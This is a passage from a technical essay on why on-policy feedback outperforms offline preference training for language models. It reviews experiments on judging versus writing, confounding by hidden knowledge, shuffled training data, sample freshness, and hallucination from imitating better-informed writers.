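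They then tested the idea behind the Sudoku example, that redundant samples make the search for a good policy easier. If so, more of them should help further. They added prompts from the fine-tuning dataset, which nearly tripled the online training data, and had the reward model label the new samples. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. So extra samples soon add little, though the original set could still have made the search easier.

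### Comparing the judges

If the reward model explains the benefit of on-policy feedback, it should judge better than the policy's implicit reward. Swamy and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model, DPO's implicit reward, and a token-level reward model, all trained on the same pairs. The token-level model adds up the log-probabilities that a policy gives to each token, without comparing them with the reference model's.

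Each judge's score was the probability it gave to the correct labels of unseen pairs, where a coin toss would score 0.5. With 1.4 billion parameters, the ordinary reward model scored 0.593, the token-level one 0.567 and DPO 0.526. With 2.8 billion, the scores were 0.610, 0.598 and 0.545.

These scores reflect confidence as well as accuracy. A judge that ranked every pair correctly, but with a reward gap of only 0.1, would score 0.525, so DPO's low score could come partly from small gaps. A best-of-N test avoids this problem because it uses only the sample the judge scores highest among N. The three judges ranked in the same order on this test as on the earlier scores when N was large enough, up to the maximum of 25.

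A larger policy improved the results, but the reward model's size made little difference. When a 6.9-billion-parameter policy wrote the summaries, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model chose among them about as well as a 6.9-billion-parameter one. Swamy and colleagues conclude that judging summaries takes a simpler network than writing them. However, choosing among 25 samples optimizes only weakly against the reward model, and larger reward models did help in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where policies moved much further from their starting points.

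### A simple judge narrows the search

The equivalence theorem concerns which functions a network can represent, not which it learns first. Large networks tend to need fewer examples to learn a simple function than a complicated one, even though they can represent both. If people's preferences follow a fairly simple rule, the reward model should find something close to it early. The online learner then searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple rule, while the offline learner searches all policies.

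For example, suppose customers ask ten different questions, and each reply can be short or long, formal or casual, and with or without an example, which makes eight possible replies per question. Customers want the same style whatever they ask. A judge that looks only at style has eight possible rules. A policy that learns a separate reply to each question has 8¹⁰ possibilities, or about a billion. Identifying the right policy would take at least 30 yes-or-no labels, but three are enough to identify the judge's rule.

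Suppose the developer collects those three labels on the first question, by comparing a short reply with a long one, a formal reply with a casual one, and a reply that has an example with one that doesn't. The offline policy learns the best reply to that question and guesses on the other nine, so on average it gets about two of the ten right. The online policy writes replies to all ten questions and learns the best reply to each from the judge's style scores. It gets all ten right, although customers gave opinions only on the first.

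The advantage comes entirely from the assumption that the judge learns a general style while the policy learns question by question. If the policy also learned a general style, three labels would be enough for it too, and the two routes would give the same result.

Swamy and colleagues have a reason to think the policy's task is harder. A policy chooses one token at a time, so its probabilities have to reflect everything that might follow. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the reference model finishes correctly 10% of the time after opening A and 50% of the time after opening B. The judge only has to recognise a correct answer. The best policy must also raise the odds of choosing B over A to 1.59 times the reference model's odds, if β is 1. A policy trained with DPO has to learn such adjustments for every token from labels on whole responses.

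Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that this can require many more labels. In their two-token task, the true reward depends on only k of d features. With n labels, and leaving out constants and smaller factors, the errors in the learned rewards are

Reward model: k log d / n

DPO: d / n

When 10 of 1,000 features matter, the reward model needs about one fourteenth as many labels as DPO for the same error. DPO loses the advantage of a simple reward because the value of the first token also depends on what the reference model is likely to write next. The reward model's better rate requires searching over sets of features, which is too slow for large problems, and a faster method has a weaker guarantee. In experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model and 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, the reward model outperformed DPO's implicit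 reward when labels were scarce.

*Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) recounts a related result about learning from experts who solve problems in different ways. The shortfall from imitating n of their demonstrations shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, while the error of a learned verifier can shrink in proportion to 1/n. With a hundred times as many demonstrations, the shortfall would fall by a factor of 10 and the verifier's error by a factor of 100.

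### Making writing easier, or judging harder

If online training works better because judging is easier than writing, its advantage should disappear on tasks where the two are equally hard. Swamy and colleagues tried to create such tasks in two ways.

The first experiment made writing easier by asking for two-word summaries, with a limit of 5 tokens instead of 53. When a response is a single choice, a policy can be computed directly from the rewards, with no later tokens to plan for. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training pairs. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a further round of online DPO raised this to 23.2%. On full-length summaries, the same extra round had raised the win rate of a model of the same size by almost 10 percentage points.

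They then made judging harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. Neither the policy nor the reward model had access to the reference summary. Judging perfectly would require the reference text for every prompt, and a model that had this text could output it as its summary. Offline DPO scored 0.354, a further round of online DPO scored 0.352, and a second offline pass scored 0.358.

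Both results match the prediction, but other explanations predict them too. Shorter responses also give errors less room to compound, and there are far fewer possible short responses for the dataset to miss. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had to predict overlap with a text it could not see, so it may have been too inaccurate to help under any explanation. The offline pairs in that test also came from the starting policy's own samples, which might have reduced the gap, although online training still helped in another run where the reference model had written all the data. Shi and colleagues cite the ROUGE-L result as a case where the policy network cannot represent the best policy, a limitation that online DPO cannot fix.

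A third test varied the amount of data. With unlimited preference pairs, an offline learner should be able to learn writing directly, and the gap should close. In an earlier version of their paper, Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the dataset and found a steady gap of 10 to 12 points. They infer that learning to write good summaries from labels alone would take far more data than they had. This result fits their view but doesn't strongly support it, because they never had enough data to reach the point where the gap should start to close.

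### An accurate judge that cannot write

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute part of this account. They agree that a policy's implicit reward is often a worse judge than an ordinary reward model, but they prove that a policy can become a perfect judge without learning to write.

An implicit reward depends on the factor by which training has changed a response's probability, however small that probability is. Suppose the reference model writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts and β is 0.1. If training raises this to once in about 45,000 attempts, correct answers can have a reward 1 point higher than any wrong answer. The policy then ranks every pair correctly but still almost never writes a correct answer.

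Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but computer scientists believe finding one is hard in general. The team trained two kinds of judge from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, an ordinary reward model and a policy that judges through its implicit reward. On new examples, the reward model was 98.0% accurate and the policy's implicit reward was 99.3% accurate, but the policy wrote no correct routes.

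They blame the implicit reward's weakness on its sensitivity to exact wording. An update that makes one good response more likely can make another with the same meaning less likely. In one experiment, they trained judges to prefer four handwritten replies that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both kinds of judge ranked these replies perfectly. When the replies were paraphrased, the ordinary reward models still ranked them all correctly, but the implicit rewards were right only 2% of the time. With larger datasets and models of up to 8 billion parameters, the implicit rewards again did worse on paraphrases and translations. They did as well as the ordinary reward models or better on new subjects, such as mathematics or code for judges trained on general chat.

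These results undermine the claim that DPO judges badly because it has to learn to write, but they support the idea that judging can be much easier than writing. They also suggest that a separate judge could help in another way, because a policy's own samples often express familiar ideas in new words, and a reward model that recognises the meaning can label them correctly.

However, online training would not help with the route-finding task, because if the policy never writes a correct route, even a perfect judge has nothing to reward.

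### When judging is not easy

A model can also fail to learn how to judge. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to evaluate its own answers had little success, and that using it as the reward model did not improve the policy. The same training raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy as a judge by 10%. A judge may therefore need knowledge that the policy lacks, although Swamy and colleagues found that small judges were sufficient for summaries.

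Shi and colleagues prove that the advantage can reverse. If the policy network can represent the best policy but the reward model cannot represent the true reward, DPO does at least as well as training against the reward model, and sometimes better. They confirm this in a small experiment in which they froze most of the reward model's layers.

*Aletheia* (2026) trains models to judge computer programs. Online reinforcement learning outperformed offline DPO by 23.3 points with models of 1.5 billion parameters and by 6.7 points with 14 billion. The smallest offline model did worse than random guessing. This task still contains a difference between judging and writing, because the models reason in writing before they reach a verdict, and comparing a verdict with the known answer is easier than reaching it. The online advantage therefore need not contradict the view that judging is easier to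 learn. The comparison also changes the learning algorithm, so it is weak evidence either way.

### A separate judge or on-policy samples?

In principle, this view requires a separate judge but no on-policy samples. Swamy and colleagues point out that someone with a reward model could compute the best policy by working backwards from every possible ending, without sampling from the policy. Developers sample only because there are too many possible texts to compute it this way. Swamy and colleagues suggest that future methods might use a reward model with off-policy data.

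Their experiments didn't depend on very fresh samples either. To save computing time, they collected all 25 summaries per prompt before each round of online DPO and did not sample again during the round, so the text matched the model's own output less closely as the policy changed. What they call online DPO is therefore close to offline training on the starting policy's text, with labels from a learned judge.

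A model can also improve a lot by training on a fixed pool of responses when a program judges them. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter base model trained on a fixed pool without generating new responses. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 33.0% to 59.8% within 240 updates, then declined as its policy moved away from the one that had generated the pool. Fresh samples may therefore matter more in long training runs than in short ones.

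Sampling alone may not be enough, even with accurate labels. Shi and colleagues prove that if the policy network cannot represent the best policy, online DPO can perform worse than a method that directly maximises the reward model's score. *DDO-RM* (2026) also treats learning a reward separately from using it. It replaces the usual noisy updates from sampled responses with a direct calculation over a limited set of candidates.

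In practice, though, a judge cannot make up for unsuitable training text. *CroCo* found little benefit from training on another model's responses when the rest of the procedure stayed the same. On-policy text can also improve the judge. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* trained three judges from the same 32-billion-parameter model, one on the policy's own responses, one on a weaker model's responses and one on a stronger model's. The policy improved most with the judge trained on the policy's own responses.

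## Does the gap remain when the data hide nothing from the model?

If on-policy feedback helps because it removes confounding, it should stop helping when there is no confounding to remove. Suppose a model that saw only the prompt wrote every response in an offline dataset, and a judge that saw only the prompt and the responses chose every label. No hidden knowledge could then link the text to the labels, so offline training should do as well as online training. Several experiments come close to these conditions, though researchers ran them for other purposes. Treating their results as a test of the confounding view is an inference from the experimental designs that does not appear in any of the papers.

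### Why these conditions remove the confounder

Let u be something that the writer of a response y knew but left out of the text, and let v be a favourable verdict. The formulas from the kidney-stone example become

P(v|x, y) = Σ P(v|x, y, u) · P(u|x, y)

P(v|x, do(y)) = Σ P(v|x, y, u) · P(u|x)

where Σ adds up the possible values of u. If the judge reads only x and y, the verdict has the same probability for every u, so changing the weights makes no difference. If the writer saw only x, the response reveals nothing about u that the prompt doesn't, so the weights are already equal. Either condition is enough to keep the labels free of confounding. Imitation also requires the condition on the writer, because private knowledge can distort what a model learns about how a text continues, whatever the labels are.

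In the example of medical notes that omit a test result, suppose half of all patients test positive, doctors recommend a drug only to them, and the drug cures 90% of patients who test positive and 20% of the others. A judge who approves a recommendation if the patient is cured will approve 90% of the recommendations in the notes, but only 55% of those from a model that recommends the drug without seeing the result. A judge who only reads the note, and finds 70% of such recommendations convincing, will approve 70% in both cases. That judge may know little about who recovers, but collecting feedback online, on the model's own recommendations, would not change the approval rate.

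In Tang and colleagues' main comparison, the judge already used no information hidden from the model being trained, because their golden model relabelled every pair from the text alone. But the responses came from other writers, who could have drawn on knowledge that model lacked. In further experiments, Tang and colleagues replaced those responses with text from their own policies.

### The same pairs in a different order

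Tang and colleagues saved all 128,000 pairs from an online run, which produced 32 pairs per step for 4,000 steps. The policy had written both responses in each pair from the prompt alone, and the smaller preference model had labelled them.

An offline learner that starts from the same model and receives these pairs in their original order repeats the online run exactly. Tang and colleagues checked this, and the training statistics matched to within about 0.1% for much of the run. They then shuffled the pairs and trained offline learners on them, using several learning rates and regularization strengths.

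With the IPO loss, offline training on the shuffled online data did little better than training on the original offline dataset, except on Chat Arena, where it came much closer to online training. On the other tasks, most of the gap remained even though the offline learner had the same prompts, responses and labels as the successful online run. Hidden knowledge among the original authors cannot explain this gap, because they wrote none of the responses in the shuffled data.

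A plausible reason order matters is that an online run corrects faults as they appear. Suppose the online policy starts adding needless apologies at step 1,000, gets poor verdicts and stops. The saved pairs include those apologies and their verdicts. An offline learner that sees the pairs in another order might develop a different fault, such as repeating the question, and the data may contain no example of it.

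The gap also depends on the loss. When Tang and colleagues used Best-of-2, which imitates the better response in each pair, shuffled data did about as well as online training over the range of KL divergence the policies reached. This result is hard to explain by confounding, because self-delusion should do the most damage under imitation. If the shuffled data contained a harmful confounder, imitating them should have hurt performance.

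On two of three tasks, scaling the policy up to 11 billion parameters also considerably narrowed the gap between online training and offline training on shuffled data, but the gap with ordinary offline data narrowed only slowly. The results for Chat Arena were unclear. A larger network should not help against a confounder, since it would only learn the misleading correlation more exactly. However, the larger policies trained for fewer steps and with smaller batches, which may have reduced the differences between methods.

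### Ranking well and writing badly

Tang and colleagues tested whether offline learners fall short because they never learn the preferences in their data. They used each policy's implicit reward to rank the pairs in the original dataset. Offline policies ranked 60–70% of the pairs correctly, while online policies ranked fewer than half correctly but wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, ranking accuracy had little correlation with win rate. No policy, online or offline, ranked its own samples significantly better than chance.

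The offline models had therefore learned the task their loss trained them on, but this had not made them good at generating responses. Offline training even lowered the probability of the preferred responses more than online training did.

These results also complicate the view that judging is easier to learn than writing. The preference model labelled the shuffled data and was a better judge than any of the policies, but offline training with IPO still fell well short. Evidently, a good judge's labels are not enough when the text is unsuitable.

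### The checkpoint as a hidden variable

A defender of the confounding view can reasonably reply that the shuffled data still hide something from the model. The data came from thousands of successive versions of the policy, and the dataset doesn't record which version wrote which response. The version affects both how a response begins and how well it ends, so it is a hidden common cause. In the original order, the learner is always the version that wrote the current pair, and shuffling removes that information.

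This could mislead a learner. Suppose early versions open with "In short" 20% of the time and end well 30% of the time, whatever the opening. Late versions use that opening 80% of the time and end well 90% of the time, again whatever the opening. In an equal mixture, 78% of the responses that open with "In short" end well, compared with 42% of the rest. But the opening has no effect, because if someone added it to responses at random, 60% would end well with or without it.

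A weakness of the reply is that both responses in each shuffled pair came from the same version. IPO learns only from the difference between the two responses, and the version is constant within each pair, just as stone size would be if doctors compared treatments only among patients with stones of the same size. In the example, the opening would not predict which of two responses by the same version wins.

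Tang and colleagues also built a dataset in which a single version of the policy, the online policy from step 4,000, wrote both responses to every prompt. The golden model labelled them. Offline learners trained on this dataset for 20,000 steps, with several learning rates, improved only slightly on the starting model and ended up far worse than the policy that had written their data. If unrecorded versions had caused the gap, these learners should have done well.

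The result is also surprising given the theory behind offline losses, which Tang and colleagues interpret as predicting an improvement on the policy that generated the data. They suspect that the theory fails because it assumes this policy could have produced every possible response, whereas a policy trained for 4,000 steps produces a much narrower range. The dataset then contains little information about the responses that the starting model tends to produce, which are the ones training has to change first.

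That also limits what the single-policy dataset can show about confounding. It removed the hidden version but also moved the text far from the starting model, which could have masked a benefit from the removal. A fairer test would use text from a single policy close to the learner.

Some of Tang and colleagues' other datasets vary that distance. In one, the reference model wrote one response in each pair and the policy from step 800 wrote the other. In another, the policies from steps 800 and 4,000 wrote one response each. The golden model labelled both sets. Pairs that included a response from the reference model gave better results, though not clearly better than the original dataset. The reference model had learned to imitate that dataset's responses during supervised fine-tuning. The pairs from steps 800 and 4,000 did no better than those from step 4,000 alone.

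These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that confounding by model version is the main problem. Pairs written by two different versions are the most open to this confounding, because the version affects both a response's style and its chance of winning. Yet one set of these mixed pairs was among the most useful, and the unmixed set from step 4,000 was among the least. Closeness to the starting model predicts the results much better than confounding by version does.

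### Text from the starting model alone

Swamy and colleagues ran an experiment that avoids both the mixture and the distance. Their fine-tuned Pythia model wrote both summaries in every pair from the prompt, and GPT-4o picked the better one based only on the text.

Online DPO from the fine-tuned model now did about as well as offline DPO. This fits the confounding view, since the gap vanished when the data hid nothing, but it also fits any explanation that gives weight to whose text the model trains on. Swamy and colleagues point out that the two methods had become almost the same. Both trained on the fine-tuned model's summaries, and the main difference was whether a reward model or GPT-4o labelled them.

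Swamy and colleagues then sampled new summaries from the policy that offline DPO had produced, labelled them with the reward model and trained for another round. The win rate, averaged over three training runs, rose again. The reward model had learned from the same unconfounded pairs, so the gain did not come from correcting for hidden knowledge. Extra training alone probably does not explain it either, because in their experiment with human labels a second offline pass had helped less than an online round.

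In work from Meta, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap (*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*). They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that generates the responses. In the offline version they never updated it, so the starting model wrote all the training responses. In the online version they updated it after every training step, and in the semi-online versions after every 5, 10 or 100 steps. In every version, the same reward model scored the chat responses and the same answer checker scored the mathematics responses.

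The table shows accuracy on the MATH500 problems and length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Updates to the generating model | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Never (offline) | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9% | – |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| Every 5 steps | – | 58.5% |
| Every step (online) | 58.7% | 62.8% |

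The chat experiment met both conditions, and online training still led by 23 points. In the mathematics experiment, online training led by 5 points. The checker there had access to the correct answer, but the model that wrote the solutions did not, so the solutions could not contain any hint of it.

A second reply for the confounding view is that the starting model might have picked up self-delusion from human text, and that judgements of its own words cure it. Even if that is true, it cannot explain the advantage of continuing to sample, because the offline version also consisted of judgements of the model's own words. It gave the starting model's guesses and their outcomes, which is the kind of data that Douglas and colleagues recommend for a trader without inside information.

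Stale text may not explain the whole difference in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, though. In some runs they updated DPO's reference model along with the generating model, and the online mathematics runs without this update were at risk of collapsing into very short answers. The chat reward model also gave higher scores to long responses, so they used a length-adjusted score to choose checkpoints.

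### How fresh the samples must be

Lanchantin and colleagues' table also shows that samples don't have to come from the latest model. In mathematics, updating the generating model every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step. In chat, updating it every 5 or 10 steps came close to fully online training, but training was too unstable at an interval of 100 steps with the settings they used.

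Tang and colleagues found a similar tolerance when they shuffled their online data by different amounts. A little shuffling left performance unchanged, but heavier shuffling reduced it. This fits the distribution-shift view if the text only needs to resemble the policy's current output, since a policy a few dozen steps old produces much the same text.

Much older samples can work if the loss takes account of who wrote them. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, propose a method called OAPL, which minimises the sum of

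( β log( π(y|x) / π_old(y|x) ) − ( r(x, y) − V(x) ) )²

Here π_old is the model that generated the samples, and V(x) is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over a group of π_old's responses to the prompt. The formula comes from the same algebra as DPO, with π_old replacing the reference model.

Suppose β is 1, correct answers earn a reward of 1, and π_old solved a problem in two of eight attempts. V is then 0.36. The loss pulls the log-ratio toward 0.64 for the correct answers and −0.36 for the wrong ones, which would raise the share of correct answers from 25% to 48%. These targets depend only on the rewards and on π_old, so they remain valid as the trained policy changes.

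Ritter and colleagues used OAPL to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, updating the sampling model every 50 steps. They compared OAPL with GRPO, which used samples at most one step old. OAPL scored higher on three sets of competition problems and remained stable when the sampling model was updated every 100 steps.

For programming, Ritter and colleagues used only two fixed batches of samples, so the sampling model fell about 400 updates behind the model being trained. Their 14-billion-parameter model matched or slightly outperformed DeepCoder, which another team had trained from the same starting model with a version of GRPO. It used about 200,000 samples, compared with about 650,000 for DeepCoder. This comparison is less reliable than the one in mathematics because Ritter and colleagues reported the best of four checkpoints and could not reproduce DeepCoder's published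 score. The loss also differs in both comparisons, so although they show that very fresh samples are unnecessary, they don't show that older ones are better.

With a plainer loss, sampling less often can do much more harm. Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate its own short, correct solutions. Continual sampling quickly shortened the model's answers and preserved its accuracy on MATH500. They also tried a version that collected solutions to 50 steps' worth of questions at a time, trained on that fixed batch for one pass and then sampled again, for seven rounds. This version shortened the answers only modestly and lost substantial accuracy.

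Nothing was hidden here either, because in each round one model had written all the solutions from the question alone. Fresh sampling still made a large difference. This may be because the imitation loss has no reference model, so it does not limit how far the policy moves from the model that wrote the batch. But Tang and colleagues' Best-of-2 learner also imitated without a reference model, and fully shuffled data did not harm it. Its responses were short, while Zhao and colleagues' model wrote long chains of reasoning, where small changes in the policy can add up over more tokens.

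### Offline data that match online training

If the gap can close without any change to the data, hidden knowledge in the data cannot have caused it. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) reports such a case. The offline dataset contained other models' responses to a public set of prompts, scored by a reward model. Online training used the same prompts and reward model but sampled the responses from the policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With DPO, KTO and GRPO, the model trained online won 1.3 to 1.6 times as often on AlpacaEval 2.0 as the one trained offline.

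They then made two changes to the offline losses:

1. At regular intervals, often after every step, they replaced the reference model with the policy as it had been one step earlier.
2. They limited the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each token to a range from 0.22 to 4.48. Beyond that range, a token no longer contributes to the update.

With both changes, all three losses did as well on the offline data as their online versions did on fresh samples. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, but that was not enough without the limit on the ratios. Offline GRPO also trained more than six times as fast as online GRPO. Similar improvements appeared with a 27-billion-parameter model and with other model families.

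The DPO loss suggests why a moving reference model could help. A pair loses weight once the policy ranks it correctly relative to the reference model. If the reference model is updated to be close to the policy, the implicit rewards return to nearly zero, so the pair regains its weight and can continue to move the policy. The limit on the ratios restrains this movement.

Liu and colleagues give a different explanation, based on prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities. They argue that people overestimate how often a model will produce extreme responses, and that training works best on text that matches these perceptions. On-policy samples match them better than random offline data does. Liu and colleagues assume, but did not test, that perceptions of text follow the same pattern as perceptions of money gambles. Their modified version of GRPO also helped in mathematics,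 where a program judged the answers. Standard GRPO did significantly worse when they sampled 64 times less often, but the modified version matched fully online training, at 59.3% on MATH500.

The offline data still had to suit the model. Training on the quarter of the data to which the starting model assigned the lowest probability gave significantly worse results than training on the rest. The average log-probability per token in that quarter was between −1.03 and −0.36, or typical token probabilities of 36% to 70%. The rest of the text was more likely still, so it was close to what the model might have generated itself. Liu and colleagues do not claim that their method works with every offline dataset, and they describe the match with online training as a pattern in their results that they cannot guarantee.

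Their online version did not use perfectly fresh samples either, since it drew new samples only about every 32 steps. That probably did not weaken it, because Liu and colleagues found that this interval gave the best results for chat.

Song and colleagues attribute the offline shortfall to a failure to stay close to the starting model. This result does not fit that explanation easily, because moving the reference model weakens the pull back toward the starting model, yet it accounted for most of the improvement. The limit on the ratios may prevent sudden drift, but the policy can still move a long way in many small steps.

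### Predictions and results

The table sets out what each explanation would lead one to expect in these experiments.

| Explanation | Expected result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Confounding by the authors' knowledge | No gap when a model writes from the prompt alone and a judge reads only the text | The gap mostly survived in Tang and colleagues' shuffled data with IPO, except on Chat Arena, and was large in Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiment. It vanished at first in Swamy and colleagues' run, but a further online round still helped |
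| Confounding by an unrecorded checkpoint | Text from a single policy closes the gap | Text from step 4,000 barely improved on the starting model, and text from the starting model alone left a large gap in chat |
| Distribution shift | Text close to the policy's current output works best, and slightly older text works nearly as well | Light shuffling did no harm, and updating the generating model every 5 to 100 steps often matched online training. Batches of 50 steps failed with Zhao and colleagues' imitation loss |
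| Coverage | The same responses give the same result in any order | True with Best-of-2 and nearly true on Chat Arena with IPO. Elsewhere a gap remained, which narrowed with larger policies on two of three tasks |
| Exploration | Good responses are enough, whoever found them | Responses from the strong policy at step 4,000 helped an offline learner very little |
| Reward-model exploitation | Better labels matter more than whose text they judge | Golden labels did not rescue the text from step 4,000, while online training did well with weaker labels |
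| Judging is easier to learn than writing | A separate judge's labels also help an offline learner | They helped little on shuffled text with IPO, but a further round on the policy's own text did help |

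## Does on-policy feedback help more when the authors of the data knew more?

Hidden knowledge cannot explain a gap between on-policy and offline learning that remains when the demonstrators know nothing the learner doesn't, but it could still widen the gap when they do know more. If it does, on-policy feedback should help most when demonstrators rely on facts, tools or context that the learner lacks. The ideal experiment would compare on-policy and offline learners twice, once with demonstrators who had the extra knowledge and once with demonstrators who did not. Researchers have come closest to this in experiments with slot machines. With language models, they have mostly varied either the demonstrators' knowledge or the source of the text, but not both.

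### Learners that repeat themselves

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) uses a variant of Ortega and colleagues' five slot machines. In each episode, one arm is correct. The expert knows which one and pulls it with a fixed probability; otherwise, it chooses at random among the other four. After each pull, the learner receives a signal indicating whether the arm was correct, but the signal is sometimes false.

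Both learners use Bayes' rule to work out how likely each arm is to be correct, then act as the expert would, given those odds. They know exactly how often the expert errs and how reliable the signal is. The only difference is that the off-policy learner counts its own past pulls as evidence, as though the expert had made them.

Swamy and colleagues varied the error rates of the expert and the signal, and ran 100 trials of 2,000 pulls for each combination. The on-policy learner matched the expert except when the signal was wrong exactly half the time and so carried no information. The off-policy learner matched the expert in some settings and failed badly in others, with a sharp boundary between them. When it failed, it picked its first arm at random and kept pulling it, so it was right in only a fifth of the trials.

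The boundary is sharp because, as in Ortega and colleagues' example, the off-policy learner gives up on a bad arm only if a bad result outweighs the false evidence from its own pull. Suppose the expert pulls the correct arm 80% of the time and each of the others 5%, so the learner treats a pull as 16-to-1 evidence that the arm is correct. If the signal is right 90% of the time, a bad result counts against the arm by only 9 to 1, so each failed pull makes the arm look better overall. If the signal is right 97% of the time, a bad result counts against it by about 32 to 1, so each failed pull roughly halves the odds that the arm is correct.

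The experiment also varied how much the expert's private knowledge shaped the data. An expert who errs 80% of the time pulls all five arms equally often, so the correct arm can't be inferred from the pulls. As the expert's error rate rose towards that level, the off-policy learner kept up with the expert over a wider range of signal reliability. On-policy learning therefore had a smaller advantage when private knowledge had less influence on the data, as the confounding view predicts.

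Both learners here knew the exact probabilities for every possible history. That rules out coverage, which Swamy and colleagues point out could explain the same trend, since a more erratic expert gets into more of the situations that the learner will face. It also rules out compounding errors in unfamiliar situations.

Swamy and colleagues' evidence from simulated robots is less clear-cut. A two-legged robot and a four-legged one had to run at a target speed that changed between episodes. The expert always saw the target. The two-legged learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly, and the four-legged learner saw the target only from step 200. They compared behaviour cloning with DAgger, testing one version of each method that saw only the current state and another that also saw the last five steps.

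Although the extra steps contain clues about the target, they made cloning perform worse on both robots, because the learner tended to repeat its previous action. They caused no sharp decline with DAgger, and the learner that saw them eventually predicted the expert's actions better than the one that didn't.

A lack of negative examples can't explain this, because DAgger's expert supplies only correct actions. Causal confusion can, because repeating the last action also predicts an expert well when nothing is hidden, as in the brake light example. Swamy and colleagues did not include an expert who didn't know the target speed. They do note that cloning had matched the expert in earlier work on standard versions of such tasks, which hide nothing. This suggests that the hidden target mattered, but the comparison is between separate studies.

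Swamy and colleagues' theory concerns long episodes. The on-policy learner's average shortfall is at most its eventual error multiplied by how much it loses in recovering from one mistake. The off-policy bound adds up the errors from every step. If the error at step t is 1/t, the eventual error is zero, but the sum reaches 8.2 after 2,000 steps and keeps growing. They prove that on some tasks the off-policy learner does roughly as badly as its bound allows.

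The on-policy guarantee assumes that the learner can recover from early mistakes and that its history eventually reveals what the expert knew. Some on-policy methods need only the environment, while others need an expert who answers questions, which Shao and colleagues consider unrealistic in many applications. A chatbot often has neither, and if it does not know who wrote a paper, writing more about the paper will not reveal the author.

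### Confident answers from better-informed writers

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that training a model to imitate people who know more than it does teaches it to make things up. Goldberg (2023) sets out the argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. Suppose people write correct answers to factual questions, and a developer trains a model to reproduce them. If the model already knows an answer, training encourages it to use that knowledge. If it doesn't, training still makes the answer more likely. The model may just memorize that fact, which does little harm, but if it generalizes, it learns to give a definite answer whether or not it knows one. The writers can't leave out the harmful examples because they don't know what the model knows.

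Reinforcement learning can discourage such guesses. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model with a 10% chance of being right loses 0.8 points on average by answering, so training favours abstaining. Goldberg adds that feedback can reinforce "I don't know" only if the model sometimes gives that answer, and suggests first using examples to teach it to. According to the news site The Decoder, Schulman also recommends demonstrations in which the writer expresses doubt or admits an error, though these show the model how to express doubt but not when. Schulman predicted that smaller models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, since they have less knowledge of their own.

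The essay *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* connects this argument to confounding. If h stands for what the writer knew, a perfect imitator produces text x with probability

P(x) = Σ P(x|h) · P(h)

where Σ adds up the possible values of h. Sampling from this formula is equivalent to guessing h and then writing as though the guess were an observation. The same problem affects requests for help. People who know a fact seldom ask about it, so a model that imitates them will ask too seldom. The hidden advantage can also be a skill. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic seldom uses a calculator, and a weaker model that copies this habit will make mistakes even though it has seen everything the person saw.

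Schulman's argument is a reason to judge the model's own answers rather than another model's, because only its own answers, marked right or wrong, would show what it does and does not know. The argument is not a reason to constantly collect new answers, because a fixed set would also show this, at least until training changed the model much.

One simpler explanation of hallucination is Goldberg's other argument, that demonstrations contain only good answers, while feedback also identifies bad ones. A learner that can test its own guesses is harder to mislead than one that sees only the examples a teacher chose. Feedback would then help even if the writers knew no more than the model.

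A theorem described in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also doesn't assume that the writer knew more than the model. Under the theorem, a model's hallucination rate is at least about twice the rate at which it misclassifies statements as valid or invalid, so a model that misclassifies 10% of statements would hallucinate at least about 20% of the time. According to the talk, a model could escape this limit by always saying "I don't know".

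Readers of Goldberg's essay raised two objections. One was that fine-tuning all of a model's weights may teach it the missing facts, as pretraining does, rather than teach it to invent them. The other was that the supervised models in Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT experiments hallucinated less than the models trained with PPO. Another reader replied that this was true only of the largest model, and by a small margin. The result also has little bearing on Schulman's argument, because Ouyang and colleagues measured hallucination on tasks such as summarization, where the answer should come from the prompt and not from memory.

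*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) applies the proposed remedy. The model answers a question, splits the answer into factual statements, and uses external sources to rate how true and informative each one is. These ratings become rewards for individual tokens. Wen and colleagues report that the method reduced hallucination on the question-answering benchmarks HotpotQA and SQuADv2 and in biographies.

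This result supports Schulman's recommendation but not necessarily his explanation. The external sources supply missing facts, the verdicts supply negative examples, and the text is the model's own, so any of the three could explain the improvement. The method uses no demonstrators, so its success cannot show that better-informed demonstrators caused the hallucinations.

### A teacher who has seen the solution

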